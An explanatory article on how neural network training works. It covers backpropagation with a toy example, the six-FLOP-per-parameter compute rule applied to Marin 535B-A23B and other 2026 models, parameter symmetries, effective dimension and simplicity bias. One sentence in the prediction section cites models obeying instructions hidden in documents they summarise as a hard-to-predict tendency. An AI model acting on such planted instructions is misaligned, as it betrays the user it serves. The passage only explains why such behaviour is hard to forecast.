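# The scale of machine learning training and why its outcomes are many and hard to predict

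## How training sets a network's parameters and what it costs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The chatbots and coding agents of the 2020s are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. The result is hard to predict because a vast number of different settings fit the training data about equally well but may behave differently on other data.

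### Parameters, layers, tokens and loss

A network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and are arranged in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without this function, a stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

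A language model does this arithmetic on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one ("unpredictable" might become "un", "predict" and "able"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12, which is roughly where an untrained model begins.

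### One training step

The smallest network that shows the whole procedure has two layers with one parameter each. The first layer multiplies the input x by a to get h, and the second multiplies h by b to get the output y. Suppose the only training example has input 2 and correct output 10, and the parameters start at a = 1 and b = 3.

The forward pass computes h = 1 × 2 = 2 and then y = 3 × 2 = 6. This example uses squared error because it is simpler here than a logarithm, so the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16.

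The next step is to compute the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. Backpropagation computes the slopes from the output back to the input, using the chain rule of calculus. The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. Since y = b × h, the slope for b is −8 × 2 = −16, and the slope for h is −8 × 3 = −24. Since h = a × x, the slope for a is −24 × 2 = −48. Both parameters have negative slopes, so a small increase in either one lowers the loss, and an increase in a lowers it about three times as much as the same increase in b.

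Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its slope times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a moves to 1.48 and b to 3.16. A second forward pass gives y = 9.35 and a loss of 0.42, and another step reduces the loss to about 0.0001.

Training is very sensitive to the learning rate. At 0.1, the first update would have changed a to 5.8 and b to 4.6, giving an output of 53.4 and a loss of about 1,880. Large networks are also sensitive to the learning rate, but in less obvious places. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a small test network in which the learning rate for one group of parameters looked fine at its original value, with the largest gradient spike about 6 times the median. Multiplying that rate by 1.2 produced spikes of about 60 times the median, and multiplying it by 1.4 produced spikes of about 700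 times the median.

Real training differs from the toy example mainly in scale. Each step averages the slopes over a batch of examples, often millions of tokens, and an optimiser such as Adam uses running averages of past slopes to scale each parameter's move. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing every slope at once, with about as much computation as two forward passes. Nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes would take billions of forward passes for a single step.

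### Pretraining and post-training

Developers of language models run this procedure in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training broadly, as everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Developers commonly train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

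*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes a model that was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then post-trained in several stages. These stages included large-scale synthesis of examples of agent work and reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Post-training changes the same parameters that pretraining set, using the same kind of step. Only the data and the quantity that the step increases or decreases are different.

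### Total and active parameters

A dense network uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest open models now use a different design, the mixture of experts, which splits many of the layers into parallel blocks called experts. A small learned component called the router sends each token through only a few of them. Such a network has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters it uses for any one token.

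The open model Marin 535B-A23B has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The router selects 8 of 384 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token. The Marin project began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. It publishes its code, data and training logs while a run is still in progress.

The memory needed for training grows with the total number of parameters, and the arithmetic grows with the number of active parameters. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, estimates that a typical set-up with Adam needs 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter itself, a more precise master copy, its slope and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes. A single Nvidia B200 chip has 185 gibibytes, so holding the model during training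 takes more than forty chips. Developers can vary either the total or the active number of parameters while keeping the other fixed. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) kept active parameters at 81.8 million across its smallest family of research networks while varying the total from 81.8 million to 764.6 million.

### Why the cost is six operations per parameter per token

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one multiplication or one addition. A simple rule gives the total for a run:

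training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

In the toy network, the forward pass used the parameter b in one multiplication, b × h. The backward pass took two multiplications, the slope −8 times h to get the slope for b, and −8 times b to get the slope to pass to the layer below. Layers in real networks have many inputs and must sum the products, so nearly every multiplication brings an addition with it. That makes 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass.

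*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, sets this out for a general layer. A layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has n = d_in × d_out parameters, which form a matrix W, and computes y = xWᵀ. Writing L for the loss, the work for one token is:

| Calculation | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | y = xWᵀ | 2n |
| Slopes for the layer's inputs | ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W | 2n |
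| Slopes for the layer's parameters | ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx | 2n |
| Total | | 6n |

The rule is an approximation that leaves out some computation. The largest omission is usually in attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Part of attention multiplies computed values by one another without using any parameters, so a count per parameter misses it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the correction for a standard dense design as a factor of 1 + s/(6h), where s is the length of the passages in tokens and h is the width of the network, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For passages of 4,096 tokens in a network 6,144 wide, this adds 11 per cent. The same paper counts 8 operations per parameter instead of 6 because its software ran the forward pass a second time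 to save memory. Reinforcement learning also requires extra computation because the model must generate its attempts before they can be graded, which takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token generated.

### The rule applied to a real run

Marin 535B-A23B finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

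A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about 79,000 years. Before the run ended, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reported a plan for 18.75 trillion tokens and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4 per cent more than the rule gives for that many tokens. A fuller count that included attention should exceed the rule's figure, but by less than 11 per cent, because three quarters of Marin's attention layers attend to no more than the previous 2,048 tokens.

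Dial reports that each step used 46.1 million tokens, so the run took 18 trillion ÷ 46.1 million ≈ 390,000 steps. The number of steps depends partly on the batch size developers choose. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of Japanese open models, describes a dense network that took 3.5 million steps to process 10.5 trillion tokens because its batches were far smaller, with about 2 million tokens in the first phase and 8 million in the second.

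Marin planned to train for about 80 days on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. That works out at about one step every 18 seconds, and roughly 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second. Wojdyla puts the utilisation at 21.5 per cent of the hardware's theoretical maximum. Moving data between chips takes time, and a mixture of experts has to move a lot of data because the experts for a given token may be on different chips.

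The cost in money is less certain, because a foundation donated Marin's compute and developers seldom publish their bills. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, puts the cost of half the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about $0.5 million on GB200 chips. At that rate, Marin's final run would cost roughly $8 million, excluding salaries, data preparation and all earlier experiments.

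### Parameter counts and compute in 2026

Not long ago a large network had millions of parameters. The smaller version of BERT, Google's influential language model of 2018, had about 110 million. Two years later the compute appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, still listed parameters in millions, although GPT-3 itself had 175 billion. Set beside recent open models, GPT-3 now looks small chiefly in the amount of text it trained on:

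| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-4, dense (2026) | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts (2026) | 32.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
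| Marin 535B-A23B (2026) | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A model's stated parameter count is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it. Of the two Japanese models, the one with nearly four times as many parameters needed less than half the compute.

A trillion parameters is no longer unusual for an open model. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion in total and 49 billion active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it trained for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. The article gives no token count, so we cannot apply the rule directly, but we can estimate the compute from the hardware. If Mistral's chips ran at the same rate as Marin's, the training took about 10^25 FLOP, four times the Marin run. Moonshot's newer model is larger still. Hugging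 Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, in 93 layers, with 16 of 896 experts selected per token. When Moonshot released the parameters in July 2026, Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described the model as the largest open-weight model in the world.

The leading closed models probably use much more compute, but their developers rarely say how much. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 200 times as much as Marin's. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model in the database to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

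These figures vary in quality. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, or the chips used and the training time, the compute can be estimated with a calculation like those above. If the developer has published neither, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

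The growth trend is better established than the estimates for individual runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a factor of roughly 10,000 in total, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. More chips, better chips and longer runs contributed to the growth in compute. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at the fivefold rate would put the largest run of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no known run confirms this.

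Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown longer by about 1.4 times a year, but that beyond roughly nine months a developer would do better to start later, with newer chips and methods. Money has been less of an obstacle so far. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, which includes research and serving customers as well as training.

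### What people choose and what training sets

People make many judgements before a training run starts. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team prepared Marin's data. They started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents, took out passages that contained the answers to benchmark tests, and sorted the remainder into 200 groups by topic and quality. They then used just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample from each group.

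According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Larry Dial led the choice of architecture, optimiser and routing, and Will Held ran the experiments behind the data mixture. They settled on 48 layers and a learning rate that rises for the first 1 per cent of the run, then falls linearly to 5 per cent of its peak.

All of this is the recipe, and people wrote every line of it. For the parameters' starting values, it specifies only a statistical distribution, from which a random number generator draws the values, beginning from a number called the seed. About 390,000 updates then adjusted these values according to the slopes. The Marin team can explain why the network has 48 layers, but nobody chose the final value of any of its 535 billion parameters.

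Any pair of parameters whose product is 5 would bring the toy network's loss to zero, and the starting point alone determined which pair training approached. Two steps of training from a = 1 and b = 3 led to about 1.56 and 3.20. With the same example and learning rate, two steps from a = 3 and b = 1 led to about 3.20 and 1.56, which gives the same loss.

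## How many networks and behaviours are possible

The toy network's two end points are different parameter settings, but both multiply the input by about 5, so they are effectively the same function. Anyone counting the possible results of training therefore has to specify whether they are counting parameter settings, functions, or the behaviours that matter to a user. Two chatbots that differ only in preferring "big" or "large" compute different functions, but hardly anyone would care. A difference on one request in a billion might still matter a great deal if that request concerned a drug dose.

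### A network with seven binary inputs

Exact counting is possible only for very small networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied one with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output that a threshold turns into 0 or 1. Each hidden unit adds a constant called a bias to its weighted sum before replacing negatives with zero, and the biases are parameters too:

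| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 7 × 40 | 40 | 320 |
| Second hidden layer | 40 × 40 | 40 | 1,640 |
| Output | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Total | | | 2,001 |

A parameter stored in 16 bits has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, so the number of settings is

65,536^2,001 = 2^32,016 ≈ 10^9638.

There are far fewer functions than settings. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 functions. On average, about 10^9599 settings produce each function, although the actual number varies extremely widely between functions.

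Some network designs cannot compute every function, whatever their parameters. A perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can compute only 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs. The two it cannot compute are "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a network with l hidden layers can compute every function of n binary inputs if each hidden layer has n + 2^(n − 1 − log₂ l) + 1 units. For seven inputs and two hidden layers, the formula gives 7 + 32 + 1 = 40 units per layer, which is the width of the network above, so that network can compute all 2^128 functions.

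Suppose a developer trains this network on 64 of the 128 rows. The data fix the output on those rows and leave the other 64 open, so up to 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is right on all 128 rows. About 83 million, or one in 220 billion, get at least 58 of the 64 unseen rows right. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment with a deeper, ten-layer network in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They trained it from 1,000 random initial settings, each time until it made no errors on its 64 rows, and got many different functions.

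The number of behaviours depends on what the user wants to know about the network. If the inputs are sensors and the output opens a valve, an operator may want to know only whether the valve stays shut when every sensor reads 0. That question sorts the 2^128 functions into two groups of 2^127. If the all-zero row was in the training data, every perfect fit gives the right answer. Otherwise, half of the 1.8 × 10^19 perfect fits open the valve. In general, k yes-or-no questions distinguish at most 2^k behaviours, so twenty questions distinguish up to about a million, for a network of any size.

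### Why so many settings share a function

Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of forty units has 40! ≈ 8.2 × 10^47 orderings, and two such layers together have about 6.7 × 10^95. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) generalises this count to at least n₁! × n₂! × … equivalent relabellings for a network with hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on.

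Rescaling works on one unit at a time. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α, because replacing negatives with zero has the same effect before or after the multiplication. Dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), where w is the incoming weights, b the bias and a the outgoing weights. The toy network's a can be traded against its b in the same way. The small network has 80 hidden units and so 80 such freedoms. At 16 bits each, they multiply the number of equivalent settings by at most 2^1,280 ≈ 10^385.

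A first-layer unit with only negative weights and a negative bias has a negative sum on every row, so it always outputs zero. Its 40 outgoing weights can then take any values without changing the network's output, which gives 2^640 ≈ 10^193 equivalent settings from one idle unit. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), classes such cases as hidden symmetries because neither swapping nor rescaling connects the equivalent settings.

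Swapping and rescaling together account for a factor of at most 10^481, far less than 10^9599. Much of the rest comes from the output threshold, because a small change to a weight usually shifts the final number too little to cross it on any of the 128 rows. A language model outputs probabilities without such a threshold, so almost any change to a weight alters its function slightly. The number of functions it can compute therefore depends on how small a difference one counts.

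Language models have exact symmetries. An attention head calculates how relevant tokens are to one another by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. Zhao and colleagues explain that, in the standard design, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and adjust the key weights to cancel the effect. For a head whose lists are 128 numbers long, this gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. In a mixture of experts, one can also swap whole experts if one swaps their entries in the router to match.

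All these changes preserve the function on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from changes that preserve only the output on a given set of examples, or only the average loss. Changes of these weaker kinds can alter the output on other inputs, so equal training loss does little to guarantee that two networks behave alike. Suppose a network computes y = ax₁ + bx₂ and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The training loss then depends only on a + b, so setting (a, b) to (5, 0) or (0, 5) gives the same loss. On the input (2, 0), however, the first setting outputs 10 and the second outputs 0.

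### Effective dimension

Because of these redundancies, the parameter count overstates how many independent adjustments the data pin down. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the difference by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter space near a solution in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

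where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the learning coefficient. If each of d parameters matters independently, λ = d/2. Redundancy makes λ smaller, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters.

In the toy network the loss is 4(ab − 5)². The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the curve ab = 5, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the strip ten times narrower, so λ = 1/2 and the network's effective dimension is one, although it has two parameters. If a and b affected the loss independently, the low-loss settings would form a small ellipse whose area would shrink a hundredfold, and λ would be 1.

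*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves a rule of this form for polynomial networks, in which the non-linear function is a power such as squaring. At well-behaved settings, λ is half of what remains after subtracting the dimension of the symmetry group from the number of parameters, and at certain exceptional settings it is lower. For the seven-input network, subtracting one direction for each of the 80 hidden units gives an upper limit of 2,001 − 80 = 1,921, though the true figure can vary from setting to setting. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Grigsby and colleagues that functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which the function changes when the parameters move slightly, can differ between two settings that compute the same function.

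For large models λ has to be estimated. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked such estimates against a more practical measure, how coarsely the parameters can be rounded before the loss rises. In theory, a solution surrounded by more low-loss volume can be rounded more coarsely, and the bits needed per parameter are roughly (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε). Holding the loss to within a millionth takes about 10 bits per parameter with no redundancy, and about one if λ is ten times smaller. They rounded models from the open Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

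That is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the networks, though the straight line covers only the range of training checkpoints the team chose to fit. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the estimation procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values. Nobody can yet give a reliable figure for the effective dimension of a large language model.

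A much smaller figure, 200, is sometimes cited too. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer found in 2021 that fine-tuning a model with 335 million parameters by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which moves the model along a fixed direction in parameter space, achieved 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. But the figure measures how little a trained model must change to learn one more task. Urdshals and colleagues point out that its relation to the effective dimension of the model itself is unclear.

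### From 2,001 parameters to 535 billion

At 16 bits per parameter, Marin 535B-A23B has about 10^(2.6 × 10^12) possible settings, a number with about 2.6 trillion digits. Reordering the 384 experts in each of 48 layers accounts for a factor of about 10^39,700, which changes the exponent by less than two parts in a hundred million.

| | Seven-input network | Marin 535B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,001 | 535 billion |
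| Settings at 16 bits | about 10^9638 | about 10^(2.6 × 10^12) |
| Conceivable functions | 3.4 × 10^38 | far more than the settings |
| Functions the network can compute | all of them | unknown, at most one per setting |
| Behaviours distinguished by k yes-or-no questions | at most 2^k | at most 2^k |

In the large network the relation is reversed, and possible functions far outnumber settings, even if we count only prompts of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^15 such prompts and about 10^(2 × 10^16) ways of assigning one next token to each, far more than Marin's settings. Almost every conceivable way of continuing text is therefore impossible for this network, whatever values its parameters take. The number of possible ways is still far too large to search by trial, and Marin's training run visited only about 390,000 settings.

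### Why following the gradient works where enumeration cannot

Even the small network has too many possible settings to try them all. Testing one setting of its 2,001 parameters on 64 rows takes about 2 × 2,001 × 64 ≈ 256,000 operations, so all the compute of the Marin run would test about 10^19 of the 10^9638 settings. If each random setting had a 50% chance of being right on each row, the search would have less than even odds of finding one that fits all 64 rows. By contrast, training for ten thousand steps on batches of ten rows takes about 1.2 × 10^9 operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

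Each trial reveals more in training than in random search. Testing a random setting gives only its loss, with no hint of where to look next. Backpropagation also gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, with little extra computation. Imagine a lock with 2,001 dials of 65,536 positions each. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may need 10^9638 attempts. If every dial also shows which way to turn, sixteen halvings per dial are enough, or 32,016 in all, and the thief can work on all the dials at once. A network's parameters interact, so the slopes are reliable only near the current setting, and training has to take many small steps instead of a few large ones.

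Going downhill is useful partly because good solutions lie in continuous regions rather than at isolated points. Fitting 64 rows exactly imposes 64 conditions on 2,001 parameters, which generally leaves about 1,937 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the fit. In larger networks, researchers have repeatedly joined independently trained solutions by a curve along which the loss stays low. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this to continuous symmetries such as rescaling, which extend each solution into a connected surface.

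Valle Pérez and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent on random batches often failed to fit the seven-input network's training rows, even after many thousands of steps. A variant that more often chose rows the network had recently got wrong succeeded in almost every case.

### Countless arrangements and a predictable pressure

These large numbers do not by themselves show that the outcome of training is unpredictable. A litre of air at room temperature, for example, holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and the number of ways to arrange them is far larger than any count above. No one can predict where a given molecule will be in a second's time, but the pressure is predictable because it is the combined effect of an immense number of impacts. Its chance variation is roughly one over the square root of the number of molecules, or a few parts in a trillion.

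An average can become more predictable even as the number of possible outcomes grows. If we pick one of the seven-input network's 1.8 × 10^19 perfect fits, with equal probability for each, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right on any particular unseen row. Its error rate over all 64 unseen rows, however, will be close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 6,400 unseen rows, there would be vastly more perfect fits, but the standard deviation would be only 0.6 points.

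For this to work, the quantity must combine many contributions, with no few of them dominating, and the contributions must vary largely independently. Suppose n contributions each have standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ).

The standard deviation of the average falls towards zero as n grows if ρ = 0. With a correlation of only 0.01, it never falls below a tenth of σ, however many contributions there are. Correlations can also stop fluctuations from averaging out in a gas. Near 31 °C and 73 atmospheres, density fluctuations in carbon dioxide become correlated over long distances and grow large enough to turn the clear fluid milky.

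Even when fluctuations are small enough that repeated trials agree, predicting their result requires knowing how probable the different outcomes are or having measured enough similar cases. For a gas in equilibrium, physicists get the probabilities by treating all arrangements with the same energy as equally likely. No comparable law exists for training large networks, so developers extrapolate from measurements of smaller or earlier runs, which works only while the new run resembles the old ones.

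Training loss is a good candidate for prediction because it averages over a great many tokens. Dial reports that Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts models, trained on 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, both finished within 1 per cent of their target loss. The answer to one unusual prompt is harder to predict because it involves no such averaging. A general tendency, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document the model has been asked to summarise, may also be hard to predict even though it affects millions of answers, because a single learned mechanism may govern them all. In that case, averaging over more prompts measures the tendency more precisely in one model but does not make it easier to predict in the next.

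## Why training favours some solutions over others

If all of the seven-input network's 1.8 × 10^19 perfect fits were equally likely, a trained network would do no better than guessing on the unseen rows. Trained networks usually do much better than guessing, so training must reach some perfect fits far more often than others. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the network's design and how much from the optimiser.

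### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, that a network able to memorise random labels can still generalise when trained on true ones. They trained an image network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it classified every training image correctly. It then got 85.75 per cent of the test images right. Next they gave every training image a random label, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network again with the same optimiser and settings. It again learned every training label, but got only 9.78 per cent of the test images right, about the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Memorising the random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories,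 a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise any training data, so the traditional explanation of generalisation does not apply to them. It held that a good model is too inflexible to memorise its data and can fit the data only by finding a real pattern. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters.

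Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising, does not solve the puzzle either. Penalising large parameters and randomly cropping the images raised test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes in a review of these experiments that most of the networks still fitted random data extremely well with regularisation.

A network this flexible also has parameter settings that fit all the true training labels but get every test image wrong. Ordinary training seldom ends up at one of them.

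### Simplicity bias

The parameter-function map assigns each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. If the parameters are drawn at random, before any training, the network has some probability P(f) of computing a given function f. The larger the share of parameter space that produces f, the higher P(f) is.

For a perceptron with two binary inputs, we can calculate these probabilities exactly. The perceptron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently and uniformly from the range −1 to 1, the functions "always 0" and "always 1" each have a probability of 13/48, or about 27 per cent. Ten others, such as "copy the first input", have a probability of 2/48 each. "Both inputs are 1" and its opposite have 1/48 each, and the two functions a perceptron cannot compute have a probability of zero.

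In larger networks the probabilities are far more unequal. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the seven-input network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. With 2^128 equally likely functions, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and their frequencies closely followed the formula

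P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128),

where r is a function's rank, from the most common to the rarest. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because functions much rarer than one in ten billion did not appear in the sample. Switching between several distributions for the parameters made very little difference.

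To see what kind of functions were common, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This is roughly the number of new patterns that appear as the string is read from left to right, an idea also used in some file-compression programs. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a record of 128 coin tosses scores high. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the shortest equivalent logical expression, gave similar results. This tendency of networks to represent simple functions more readily than complex ones is called simplicity bias.

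A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly objects can be described, relates the two quantities:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f. The network's design determines the constants a and b, which have the same values for every function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, so 30 extra bits divide it by about a billion.

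Data compression helps explain the bound. An efficient code gives common outcomes short labels, and an outcome of probability P gets a label of about log₂(1/P) bits. Anyone who knows the network's design can in principle work out all the probabilities, reconstruct the code and turn a label back into its function. A highly probable function therefore has a short description, consisting of the design and a short label, so a function with no short description cannot be highly probable. The bound only limits how probable a function can be, so a simple function may still be rare. It also doesn't prove that any particular network is biased, which is why the sampling experiment was needed.

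### From simplicity to accuracy on new data

Simplicity bias helps only if the true pattern in the data is fairly simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex target functions, its error on unseen rows rose, and it generalised poorly on random targets.

They also used a theorem that turns the bias into a guarantee. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random parameters gets all m training examples right. If we draw networks at random and keep one that does, its expected error ε on new examples satisfies

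−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

except with a small probability δ that the training set is unrepresentative. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and random networks fit them no more often than coin tosses would, so that P(U) is 2^−m. For large m the theorem then guarantees only an error of at most about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. If the labels follow a pattern that random networks produce more readily, and P(U) is e^(−0.1m), the guaranteed error falls to about 10 per cent.

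This explains much of the random-label experiment, because the guarantee depends on the labels as well as the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, sorted into two groups, and computed the bound as 13.4 per cent, against an actual error of 2.3 per cent. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5 and 32.0 per cent. As they randomised more of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound and the actual error rose together.

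### The volume hypothesis

The theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data perfectly, whereas real networks reach their fit by following the gradient. To apply the guarantee to real networks, we have to assume that training reaches each function about as often as random drawing would. According to the volume hypothesis, which is a claim of this kind, networks generalise mainly because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space, so an optimiser that reaches low loss will probably arrive at one of them.

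In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption directly. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of examples, to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting points. Every run fitted the 10,000 training images perfectly, so the resulting functions differed only in their answers on 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates random networks and becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

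For the most common functions, the two methods typically gave probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the random draws. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs. Other optimisers gave similar results, as did networks trained on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. The main weakness is the approximation, since real networks have finite width. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that it closely matched direct sampling on sets of ten images.

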